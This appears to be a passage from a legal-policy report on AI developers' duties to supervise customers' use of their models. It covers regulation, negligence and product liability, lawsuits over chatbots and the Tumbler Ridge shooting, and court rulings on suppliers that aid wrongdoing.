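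The accord mostly concerns the behaviour of models. It mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems in unintended ways. Monitoring for these dangers might expose a customer trying to make a chemical weapon, but the reported terms don't require a company to identify its customers or suspend those that break the law. Amazon and Microsoft, which rent other developers' models to customers through their cloud services, are not among the six signatories.

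### How the instruments compare

| Instrument | Binding on developers? | Supervision steps | Military use |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Guiding Principles | No | Look for harm by customers, use leverage, consider leaving | Covered |
| OECD Guidelines | No, but people can file complaints | Much the same, with enhanced diligence in conflict | Covered |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Yes | Inform integrators; for systemic-risk models, assess risks from use and report serious incidents | Exclusively military systems excluded |
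| Code of Practice | Voluntary way to comply with the Act | Monitor after release, with a choice of methods | Same exclusion |
| EU ban on abusive sexual images | Yes, for providers of AI systems | Prevent foreseeable misuse and correct reported cases | Same exclusion |
| EU due diligence directive | From July 2029, for the largest companies | None over customers' use | Customers' use not covered |
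| SB 53 | Yes | Disclose use restrictions, follow own framework, report critical incidents | Lawful US federal activity excluded |
| RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Publish a framework and report safety incidents | Ordinary targeting outside its main concern |
| White House accord | No | Monitor models in deployment and hire auditors | No specific terms reported |

### The journalist's letter

Under the UN Guiding Principles, the integrator in the hypothetical case has probably contributed to the harm, since it built software for the army to rank people for attack. The developer supplied only a general-purpose model, so it is at first only directly linked to the harm.

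If the journalist's letter names the software, the army and particular attacks, the allegation is specific enough to investigate. The developer should then question the integrator and check any records it or a cloud company holds. Even if the army runs its own copy, the developer has some leverage over the integrator, which may want updates or the next model. A developer that ignores the letter risks becoming a contributor itself. The victims could then complain to the National Contact Point in the developer's country, if it has one, but they could not obtain an order to suspend the account.

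The statutes offer them less. The AI Act does not apply to the software if the integrator sells it only for military use. The developer may still have to give the integrator documentation about the model, which would help the integrator improve the ranking. If the integrator had sold a version to an EU police force for assessing suspects, it could have faced all the high-risk obligations from December 2027.

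The American measures do not clearly cover the attacks either. Even a strike that killed more than 50 people might not count as a catastrophic risk in California, because a commander who uses a ranking to choose targets is exercising some human oversight and the model has not escaped anyone's control. An auditor working under the White House accord could confirm that the developer's internal controls were working properly even though the developer had not yet replied to the journalist.

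## Product liability and negligence claims

People harmed by a deployer can also sue the developer under long-standing negligence and product liability law. The Trump administration has embraced such lawsuits as an alternative to new safety rules. But *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that few precedents show how careful developers must be or how they share responsibility with deployers.

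### What an injured person must prove

Product liability covers only products, which American courts have usually taken to mean physical goods. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two mushroom pickers who had relied on an encyclopaedia and become so ill that they needed liver transplants. It held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but suggested that faulty software might be. A language model is software that produces text, so lawyers can argue either way. An injured person will probably do better to challenge a flaw in the model's design, such as a missing safeguard, than a particular answer. Negligence claims avoid this problem because they can concern any careless conduct.

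The product must also be defective. American law imposes strict liability for manufacturing defects, such as a faulty sensor. But *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025) explains that courts usually treat harmful AI output as a design defect because it results from training. The injured person then generally must show that the developer could reasonably have made the model safer, which is close to proving negligence. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, also thinks courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable under current law. Plaintiffs would then have to prove that the developer was careless in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards.

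A product can also be defective because its maker failed to warn of a danger. Warnings help honest deployers. For example, a hospital warned that a model misreads certain scans can have a doctor check them. But a warning won't stop a deployer that intends harm.

Deliberate misuse is hard to describe as a product defect, just as a car is not defective because a bank robber escapes in it. A plaintiff would have to argue that a reasonably designed model refuses certain requests, or that a reasonably designed service detects abuse. The second argument is more plausible when the developer hosts the model, because the developer can then build detection into the service.

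Manufacturers have to allow for foreseeable misuse of their products, such as people standing on chairs. An AI developer can hardly call fraud or unlawful surveillance unforeseeable if its own usage policy forbids them by name. But it need not take every possible precaution. Under the Learned Hand test, named after an American judge, leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm it would prevent (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L.

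Suppose investigating a customer would cost $50,000 and prevent a loss of $20 million. If the chance of that loss is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $20,000, and the developer can reasonably skip the investigation. If a credible complaint raises the chance to 1 in 50, the expected loss becomes $400,000, and skipping the investigation looks careless. Real probabilities are much harder to estimate, but the example shows why a warning about one customer can matter more in court than general knowledge that some customers are criminals.

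The plaintiff must then prove causation, usually by showing that the harm would probably not have happened if the developer had taken care. That is difficult if the deployer could have switched to another model. Herbosch suggests borrowing the "loss of chance" rule from medical malpractice, under which a doctor whose carelessness deprives a patient of a 30% chance of avoiding harm pays 30% of the damages. A developer could likewise pay 30% of the damages from an attack that its intervention would have had a 30% chance of stopping. However, American courts have mostly limited the rule to medical cases.

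Finally, the developer can blame whoever committed the misuse. A deliberate crime by someone else often ends a supplier's responsibility, unless the risk of that crime was the reason the supplier should have taken care. American law also imposes no general duty to control other people or to protect strangers from them. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff* (1976), in which a patient told his psychotherapist that he meant to kill a young woman, and later did. California's Supreme Court held that the therapist's relationship with the patient created a duty to take reasonable steps to protect her. A developer's relationship with most of its customers is much more distant, but unlike the therapist, the developer supplies the tool that is misused.

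### When the customer is a business

A developer whose customers build its model into their own products can often rely on the component supplier rule. Under this rule, the maker of a sound component is not liable merely because another company builds it into a dangerous product. The maker may be liable if the component was defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in the integration and the integration made the finished product defective. A developer that only sells access to a general-purpose model is in a better position than one that sends engineers to adapt the model for a police force. This gives developers a reason to stay out of their customers' projects, even though being involved might help them notice misuse.

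Under the sophisticated intermediary rule, a supplier can sometimes rely on a knowledgeable business customer to warn the people who will use the product or be exposed to it. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), California's Supreme Court held that the supplier must actually rely on the customer and that its reliance must be reasonable. The court ruled against the supplier, which had sold asbestos to a manufacturer, because it had not established that it relied on the manufacturer to give warnings. An AI developer could reasonably rely on a large hospital to train its doctors, but not on an integrator to warn buyers if it knew the integrator was hiding the model's faults from them.

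Negligent entrustment poses a greater legal risk to developers. Someone who supplies a thing can be liable for the resulting harm if they knew, or had reason to know, that the recipient was likely to use it dangerously. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), K-Mart had sold a rifle to a visibly drunk man, who then shot his former girlfriend and left her paralysed. Florida's Supreme Court held that she could sue K-Mart for negligent entrustment.

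It is unsettled whether this doctrine covers access to software, but it would suit a hosted model fairly well. The shop handed over the rifle once, while a developer chooses to keep serving a customer and may learn more about that customer over time. The doctrine still depends on what the supplier knew or had reason to know about the particular customer, so it does not obviously require a developer to investigate its customers.

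Some duties continue after a sale. Many American states require a maker to warn customers about a serious danger it discovers later, if it can identify and reach them and the risk justifies the expense. Makers usually do not have to recall a product unless a government orders it. German negligence law is stricter, because it requires manufacturers to keep watching for dangers after a sale. In a 1986 case about a fatal motorcycle accident, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that this duty could extend to accessories made by other companies. An AI developer might have to watch for dangerous combinations of its model with other software. But this duty concerns how products behave in use, and a developer could fulfil much of it by studying accident reports, without checking whether its customers obey the law.

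### The new EU directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product, so plaintiffs no longer have to argue that it is one. The new rules apply to products placed on the EU market after 8 December 2026, and a 1985 directive still governs earlier ones. The explanatory recitals in the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) say that software is covered even if customers only use it through the cloud, and they treat the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. Information as such is not a product, so courts may still have to decide whether a harmful answer is a software defect or only bad information.

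Liability is strict, but the injured person still has to prove a defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If an integrator's product is defective because it contains a defective model, the injured person can claim against both the integrator and the model's developer. The developer is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the design of the integrator's product or from the integrator's instructions.

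Under the directive, courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use a product. According to the recitals, this includes "misuse that is not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a machine operator losing concentration or children behaving in predictable ways. Another recital, on when courts may presume a defect, refers to "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". Both descriptions fit a tired nurse who makes a mistake using a model much better than a company that uses one to commit fraud. The directive therefore gives victims of deliberate misuse less help than its broad definition of a product might suggest.

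Manufacturers can normally escape liability by proving that a defect probably arose after they put the product on the market. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software, an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety, and that cause is within their control. A product stays within the manufacturer's control as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. A developer that hosts its model and can change it at any time would find it very hard to argue that the model had left its control.

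If people discover a way to make a hosted model give dangerous medical instructions, for example, and the developer fails to fix the flaw, a court could find the model defective even though nobody knew of the flaw at launch. Yet the recitals also state that the directive creates no obligation to supply updates. A manufacturer can therefore lawfully leave a flaw unfixed, but it may have to pay compensation if someone is hurt as a result.

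A third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. If a criminal exploits a security flaw in a product, the manufacturer still owes the victim full compensation, though it may be able to recover some of the money from other companies that share the liability. This rule applies only when the product is defective, and a deployer's misuse does not by itself create a defect.

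The directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property and loss of data, except property used exclusively for work and data used for professional purposes. Only natural persons, not companies, can claim. Pure financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not qualify by themselves, which excludes much of the harm that deployers are likely to do. A job applicant rejected by hiring software because of their race would need to use a different law, as would a customer cheated by an insurer.

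The rules on evidence may do more to change developers' behaviour. Once a claimant has shown that a claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant records. If the developer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the developer proves otherwise. The same presumption applies if the product cannot keep logs that the law requires to protect against the harm in question. Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link when a claimant faces excessive technical difficulties in proving it but shows that it is likely.

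Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a developer cannot use its terms of service to exclude liability to an injured person. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity. When an integrator puts such software into a commercial product, the injured person can sue the integrator but not the original developer. The directive has no military exemption like the one in the AI Act, but it applies only to products supplied for the EU market or first used in the EU.

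### Lawsuits over chatbots

The American cases mostly concern consumers. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother of a 14-year-old boy in Florida sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters. She alleged that the app had drawn her son into a harmful dependence before he killed himself in February 2024. Her claims included negligence and defective design. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of them to proceed and rejected, at that stage, the argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) also mentions this ruling. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed.

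The judge also let the mother sue Google as the maker of a component, because the complaint plausibly alleged that Google had taken a substantial part in integrating its models into the app. This part of the ruling is the most relevant to developers that supply other companies. But the judge only decided that the claim could go ahead. Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury heard the evidence.

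The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They claim that ChatGPT was defectively designed and that OpenAI was negligent and failed to warn users. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI's systems had identified 377 of the messages as self-harm content. If so, the company cannot easily argue that it could not have noticed. OpenAI denied in November 2025 that ChatGPT had caused the death. According to its court filing, described by Insurance Journal (2025), the chatbot had told Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. OpenAI also argued that he had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms. By early December 2026, no reported ruling had decided whether the company was liable.

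The attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida had done so in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the eight states' main charge is that OpenAI promoted its products as safe when they were harmful, particularly to children. Iowa added a separate count about the testing of autonomous agents. The states filed in separate courts, and the cases were still at an early stage in December.

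These suits are a poor guide to whether a developer must supervise its customers, because they largely concern what OpenAI told the public. They do suggest that a state could bring a similar claim against a developer that advertises careful monitoring but does very little, even if the developer had no duty to monitor.

### The Tumbler Ridge claims

The lawsuits over a school shooting in Canada bear much more directly on whether developers must supervise how their models are used. On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had detected and banned her ChatGPT account the previous June without telling the police, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). She opened a second account. The complaints, as Claims Journal (2026) describes them, allege that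 an automated system had flagged the first account for "gun violence activity and attack planning", and that members of the safety team recommended referring it to the police. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised that the company had not reported it.

Victims of the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting, their families and the government of British Columbia are suing OpenAI in California. Their claims include negligence, and the victims and families also accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the shooter, Van Rootselaar. In September OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the cases so that they could be tried in British Columbia, whose laws and institutions they concern (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). It also argues that it had no legal duty to alert the police. *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (Bot Mutiny, 2026),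 which summarises the motion from a TechCrunch report, says OpenAI denies having the special duty of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person. OpenAI adds that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times.

The comparison with a therapist is fair but limited, because a therapist knows the patient personally and is trained to judge threats, while OpenAI has a vast number of users, many of whom write about violence in fiction. But the plaintiffs do not need to establish a duty to read everyone's conversations. They can argue that because OpenAI had already looked at this account and thought it dangerous enough to ban, it had a narrower duty to consider carefully whether to warn someone. They would still have to prove that a report to the police would have prevented the shooting.

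In the latest ruling, on 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT, except for some material such as advice on weapons. She did not decide any of these liability questions. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI had invoked the Stored Communications Act, a federal law restricting the disclosure of users' electronic communications, but had failed to show that it applies to ChatGPT. If other courts agree, developers will find it harder to argue that the Act prevents them from reporting a dangerous customer.

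In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A stalking victim in California alleges that the company failed to suspend her stalker or warn the people named in his chats. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports her allegation that OpenAI had previously deactivated his account after flagging it for activity related to mass-casualty weapons.

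### From users to deployers

In most of these cases the defendant ran the chatbot, stored the conversations and dealt directly with the user. A developer that supplies its model to a deployer may do none of these things, particularly if the model runs on the deployer's own network. The deployer also makes its own decisions about design and safeguards, and it is often the more obvious company to sue. For example, Axios mentions patients who have sued their health insurers over AI systems that they say wrongly denied them care.

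Knowing who their business customers are puts developers at a legal disadvantage. A consumer can easily get around a ban by opening a second account, as Van Rootselaar did, and can use a false name. But when a company signs a large contract, the developer has its address and billing record, and perhaps a salesperson who visits. If a court decides that OpenAI should have acted on a flagged individual, a developer that ignored a flagged corporate customer would struggle to explain why it should owe less care. The component claim against Google in *Garcia* also carries over, mainly to developers that help build the customer's product.

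Since January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* (Assembly Bill 316) has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and they can argue that others were at fault, according to the summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

AB 316 would matter most if an AI agent did something nobody asked for. It changes little when a deployer deliberately misuses a model, because the developer will blame the deployer, not the AI. The law also creates no new duty of care, so a plaintiff must still establish one.

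### Whether the law requires monitoring

No reported ruling in these cases has held that an AI developer must monitor its business customers. A court could still reach that result under negligence law by deciding, after an injury, that a careful company would have monitored them. Normally nobody can sue a developer for failing to monitor until someone is hurt. A regulator could fine a company for missing logs, but an injury claim only lets victims recover their losses.

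Developers also cannot safely assume that common industry practice is good enough. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather forecasts. Few tug owners supplied radios then, but Judge Learned Hand's court still held the owners responsible, because radios were cheap and an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. If automated scans for serious misuse become cheap and reliable, a court could similarly hold a developer responsible for not using them. A court would have less reason to require human review of ordinary business records, which costs more and intrudes on customers.

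Liability can also discourage companies from looking for misuse, much as due diligence can discourage governments. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs have a strong argument partly because OpenAI scanned for violence and found it. Negligence law covers what a company should have known, but what it actually knew is much easier to prove. A careful developer therefore risks creating evidence against itself each time it flags a customer and decides to do nothing.

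The case for a duty to act on specific warnings is much stronger. After a credible complaint, harm is more foreseeable and the developer can take an inexpensive precaution, such as questioning the customer. The complaint could also support a claim of negligent entrustment if the developer kept supplying the model. Even then, the court would be deciding who should pay for an injury, and the answer could vary by state and country.

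### Suing over the attacks

In the hypothetical case, relatives of people killed in the attacks might consider suing the integrator and the developer. They would probably have a better claim against the integrator, which designed the software that ranked people for the army.

The first difficulty is identifying a defect. If the software correctly identified civilians whom the army wanted to kill, it worked as the army intended. If it mistook civilians for fighters, the relatives could call it defective, but the developer would answer that its general-purpose model was only a component and that the integrator had chosen how to use it. That answer would be less convincing if the developer's engineers had helped tune the rankings.

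A negligence claim would depend heavily on the journalist's letter, because the developer may have had no reason to suspect this army before it arrived. If the developer ignored a detailed letter while still serving the integrator from its own servers, the relatives could argue that it had kept supplying a tool to someone it had reason to think dangerous. They could claim only for attacks after the letter, and would have to show that cutting off the model would probably have prevented those attacks. If the army ran its own copy, they would almost certainly be unable to show this.

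Claimants face further obstacles when the military uses the product. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Relatives sued the United States and the companies that had made the ship's Aegis air defence system. A federal appeals court rejected the claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992). It held that American forces in combat owe no duty of care to the people they fire at, and it gave the manufacturers the same protection. A contractor also has a defence if the US government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about.

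Those defences protect suppliers to the US government, so a developer whose model reached a foreign army could not simply rely on them. It could argue that the case belonged in another country, as OpenAI has done over Tumbler Ridge, or that judges should not rule on how an ally conducts a war. The relatives would also need the army's targeting records, which a court in the developer's country would have little power to obtain. The new EU directive would not help them if the integrator had supplied the software only to an army outside the EU.

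## Court rulings on suppliers who knew of customers' wrongdoing

Victims can also accuse a developer of helping its customer commit the wrong. Such a case depends much more on what the developer knew and intended than a negligence claim does. Between 2023 and 2026, the US Supreme Court decided four cases in which claimants accused companies of helping people who misused their products. The companies won all four. But prosecutors in Europe have charged companies and executives over their dealings with armed forces, and an American court has held a spyware maker liable for hacking on behalf of its customers.

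### Four defeats for claimants

In 2017 a gunman killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub on behalf of the terrorist group ISIS. One victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under the Anti-Terrorism Act, which allows claims against anyone who knowingly gives substantial assistance to an act of international terrorism. The family alleged that the companies had known for years that ISIS used their platforms to recruit and raise money.

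The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in May 2023. According to the official summary in Justia's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), aiding and abetting requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in the wrong. The companies had treated ISIS like any other user, and nobody alleged that it had planned the attack on their platforms. The family also identified no duty for such services to cut off customers they discover are breaking the law. The Court added that even if that duty existed, breaching it would not amount to assisting this attack.

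This is probably the Court's most direct statement on whether suppliers must act against their customers, but it is narrower than it sounds. The family had not identified a duty to act, and the Court did not rule out a legislature or state court creating one. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined the opinion on the understanding that it was narrow, according to Akerman's *Social Media Companies Not Liable for Aiding and Abetting ISIS*. The Court also relied on the companies' distant and largely indifferent relationship with most of their users, a description that fits a free social media account much better than a contract to supply AI to a ministry.

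Mexico's lawsuit against American gun manufacturers concerned a longer supply chain. Mexico alleged that they had aided dealers who illegally sold guns to traffickers for the drug cartels. A federal statute blocks most lawsuits against gun makers but makes an exception for a company that "knowingly violated" a law on selling or marketing firearms, as Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025) explains. Mexico therefore tried to show that the manufacturers were accomplices to the dealers' crimes.

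In June 2025, all nine justices of the US Supreme Court ruled against Mexico in its suit against gun manufacturers. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a manufacturer is "not an accomplice to every unaffiliated retailer" it fails to keep within the law (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson*, 2025). The manufacturers sold to middlemen they did not control, who supplied both honest and dishonest dealers. In a separate opinion, Justice Jackson objected that Mexico had not identified the dealers who broke the law (Howe, *Justices reject Mexico's suit against gun manufacturers*, 2025). An AI developer could make Jackson's argument if someone accused it of helping unnamed customers of its integrators, but not if the accusation named the customer.

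### Cox and the 163,148 notices

Cox Communications provides internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a firm working for Sony and other music companies sent Cox 163,148 notices about connections that people had used to copy music illegally. Under Cox's policy, a subscriber could lose service after 13 notices. Cox terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement in that period, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement identified.

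A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion in damages against Cox, an internet provider. An appeals court set aside the award but still held Cox liable because it had kept serving connections it knew people were using to infringe copyright. The Supreme Court reversed the liability finding in March 2026.

Under the majority opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, knowledge is not enough for this kind of copyright liability. The copyright owner must show that the provider intended people to use its service to infringe, and can do so only by showing that the provider actively encouraged infringement or sold a service tailored to it. The Court defined a tailored service as one with no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Internet access and general-purpose AI models both have many lawful uses.

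Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority's test was too narrow. She would have kept the ordinary law of aiding and abetting, under which a court can infer intent if the helper knew that harm was practically certain. In her example, someone who gives another person a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot someone with it, may be responsible for the shooting even without wanting it. Cox was not liable under this approach because it knew which connection someone had used but not who that person was.

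Her objection to the majority's rule is more relevant to deployers. According to Mondaq's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, she complained that the rule would protect even a provider that knew its customer was a company whose website held only pirated material. An AI developer that knows one of its business customers exists to commit fraud is in much the same position. Two justices would apparently have allowed a copyright claim against such a provider, but the other seven adopted a rule that would defeat it.

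### Cisco and the surveillance system

The allegations against Cisco Systems, which makes networking equipment, were much graver. Members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Chinese government banned in 1999, said Cisco had helped build the "Golden Shield", a system that police used to find members and torture them. They alleged that Cisco executives had met Chinese leaders and expressed support for the system's aims, and that Cisco brochures had advertised the system's usefulness against Falun Gong. They also alleged that Cisco engineers in California had designed ways to identify believers from their internet activity and kept upgrading the system. Sotomayor set out these allegations in her dissent, but no court had tested them at trial.

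In June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ended the claims in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* without deciding whether such conduct would amount to assisting torture. The plaintiffs relied mainly on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that gives federal courts power to hear foreigners' claims for violations of international law. The Court held, by six votes to three, that judges may not create new rights to sue for such violations, so nobody can use that statute to sue a company for aiding them. One plaintiff also sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, which the Court held does not cover people who aid torture. Justices Kagan and Jackson dissented on the older statute but agreed with that result, while Justice Sotomayor dissented on both.

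According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe*, Cisco had also asked the Court to decide whether a helper must share the wrongdoer's purpose or need only know about it, but the Court did not answer that question. The decision makes it much harder for foreign victims to sue an American supplier in federal court, but the Court did not approve of what Cisco allegedly did.

The *Cisco* ruling may also affect companies that send staff abroad. CACI, an American contractor, supplied interrogators to the US military in Iraq. Three former prisoners sued it over torture at Abu Ghraib, and a court held it liable. In July, CACI (2026) asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment, arguing that *Cisco* had removed the legal basis for it.

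### What the rulings settle for AI

None of the four cases involved an AI developer. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) infers that *Cox* will make it harder to sue AI companies whose users infringe copyright. In *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox*, Magnani expects "profound implications" for these companies. Both are probably right about copyright, but someone a deployer has defrauded or injured would rely on other laws.

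Even in copyright, *Cox* left vicarious liability in place. A company can be vicariously liable without knowing of the infringement if it profits directly from it and could have supervised the infringer. Cox avoided vicarious liability because it charged subscribers a flat monthly fee whatever they did. Many AI developers charge by usage, so they may earn more when a customer infringes more. A court would still have to decide whether that counts as profiting directly from the infringement.

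Outside copyright, the state of mind required for liability remains unclear. Mentzer (2025) notes that courts have drawn meaningfully different tests from largely the same precedents, and proposes a sliding scale. *Taamneh* already contains something similar, since stronger evidence of knowledge can make up for weaker evidence of assistance, and vice versa.

### Cases that reached suppliers and executives

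In *Atchley v. AstraZeneca UK Limited*, Judge Pillard (2026) allowed terrorism claims against drug and medical equipment companies to proceed because their alleged dealings were far from ordinary business. Victims of Jaysh al-Mahdi, an Iraqi militia, allege that the companies paid bribes, typically 20% of a contract's price, to win business from a health ministry the militia controlled. They also allege that the companies gave free drugs that the militia could sell to fund attacks. The victims must show that the companies knew their help would be used for attacks or would make attacks materially more likely. Knowing that the help went to a terrorist group is not enough. The companies asked the Supreme Court in August 2026 to take the case (AstraZeneca, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, 2026).

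The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia applied the same test in 2026 to claims that cryptocurrency platforms had aided Hamas's attacks of 7 October 2023. It dismissed the claims because the platforms' poor compliance and general knowledge did not connect them closely enough to the attacks.

French law requires less for complicity. Lafarge, a cement company, paid ISIS and other armed groups in 2013 and 2014 to keep its Syrian plant running. In 2021 France's highest criminal court held that a company can be complicit in crimes against humanity without wanting them to happen. Knowingly paying millions of dollars to an organisation with a purely criminal purpose can be enough, even if the motive is commercial. In 2022 Lafarge pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiring to support terrorist groups and agreed to pay $778 million. In late 2025 a Paris court tried the company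 and former managers for financing terrorism, separately from the investigation into crimes against humanity.

In Sweden, prosecutors charged two former leaders of the oil company Lundin, Ian Lundin and Alex Schneiter, with complicity in war crimes in Sudan between 1999 and 2003. The prosecutors allege that the company asked Sudan's government to have its army secure an oil area, and that the two men knew, or did not care, that the army would do this unlawfully. Both men deny the charges. The trial opened in Stockholm in September 2023 and was still running at the end of 2025. The case concerns an alleged request for military action, which goes well beyond selling a product.

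A Dutch case is closer to ordinary supply. Frans van Anraat sold Iraq a chemical used both in industry and to make mustard gas. Dutch courts convicted him of complicity in war crimes because he knew what Saddam Hussein's government would do with it. A product's lawful uses are therefore a much weaker defence in a European criminal court than they were for Cox.

WhatsApp sued NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company, for its own conduct rather than for helping its customers. NSO sold its Pegasus software to governments, which used it in 2019 against about 1,400 WhatsApp users. NSO argued that its customers operated the software. In December 2024 a federal judge in California held NSO liable for hacking and for breaking WhatsApp's terms. A jury awarded about $168 million in 2025, but the judge cut the punitive part to about $4 million and barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp again. NSO appealed.

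| Case | State of mind at issue | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Taamneh* | Conscious and culpable participation | Claim failed |
| *Smith & Wesson* | Intent to help particular illegal sales | Claim failed |
| *Cox* | Intent, shown by encouragement or tailoring | Claim failed |
| *Cisco* | Not decided | No right to sue |
| *Atchley* | Knowledge that the help would further attacks | Claim may proceed |
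| Lafarge (French complicity ruling) | Knowledge of the crimes, without sharing their aim | Charge allowed |
| Lundin | Understanding or indifference, as alleged | On trial at the end of 2025 |
| NSO Group | Its own intentional hacking | Liable; appealed |

### Custom models and on-site engineers

American courts generally protect a company that sells the same service to everyone, even if it knows that some customers are criminals. The protection weakens when the company gives a wrongdoer special treatment, encourages the wrongdoing or takes part in it.

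Custom work alone does not cross that line. A developer that trains a model on a police force's documents so that it understands local abbreviations has not tailored it to any wrongdoing. Training the model to identify members of a banned religion would be very different if the developer knew that the police tortured those members. Even that model might fall outside the narrow definition in *Cox* if it also had substantial lawful uses. Under *Taamneh*, however, the custom work would be evidence of substantial help closely connected to the crime.

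A supplier faces a further risk when its engineers work at the customer's offices, because they may see what the customer is doing. Courts assessing assistance consider, among other factors, whether the helper was present when the wrong took place. An engineer who repairs a login system learns little about the customer's conduct, but if an engineer adjusts a ranking after each round of arrests, it is hard for the supplier to argue that it was uninvolved.

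Hosting a model is harder to classify. The developer's own computers run the model each time a customer sends a request, which looks more like participation than selling a gun does. If a customer directed a hosted AI agent to break into a computer network, the victim might sue the developer directly, as WhatsApp sued NSO. The developer would have a good defense if it had neither intended the break-in nor built the agent for that purpose.

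### Whether monitoring creates liability

These rulings, like negligence law, give developers some reason to worry that looking for misuse will create evidence against them. In *Taamneh*, the Court counted the platforms' lack of careful screening among its reasons for finding that they had not culpably taken part in the attack. In *Atchley*, the victims cited the companies' compliance departments as evidence that the companies must have seen press reports about the militia. Under Sotomayor's approach, Cox escaped liability because of a gap in its knowledge, which an AI developer could easily close by reading a customer's requests.

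In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, an online service, could be liable as a publisher for a user's defamatory post, partly because it screened its message boards. Congress reversed that result the next year in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, so that services could moderate content without taking on such liability. Whether Section 230 protects AI developers is unsettled.

*Cox* removes much of the worry in copyright law, because a provider that learns of infringement and does nothing is no longer liable for that reason alone. The Court treated Cox's warnings and suspensions as evidence that the company had discouraged infringement. But the ruling also removes a reason to act against infringers. Congress had offered internet providers protection from copyright claims if they adopted a policy of terminating repeat infringers, and Justice Sotomayor objected that providers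 no longer need that protection.

*Cox* does not change criminal law or the role of knowledge in negligence, export control or terrorism cases. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* contrasts *Taamneh* with an earlier decision that read the ban on "material support" for terrorist groups broadly. A developer that discovered such a group among its customers and kept serving it could be committing a crime.

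Deliberate ignorance is a poor defence because American courts can treat it as knowledge, much as BIS does. A developer can also learn of misuse from outsiders, as Cox did from the music companies' notices. Monitoring therefore adds most to a developer's legal risk when the developer finds serious misuse that nobody else has reported and keeps serving the customer as before. A developer that promptly suspends the customer faces much less risk from what it found.

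### Who helped the army

In the hypothetical case, the integrator is again the more natural defendant. If it designed the ranking software to select people whom the army could not lawfully attack, it would be in a similar position to the one Cisco was alleged to be in. Before the journalist's letter arrives, the developer is more like the gun manufacturers, because a middleman stands between it and a customer it may never have heard of.

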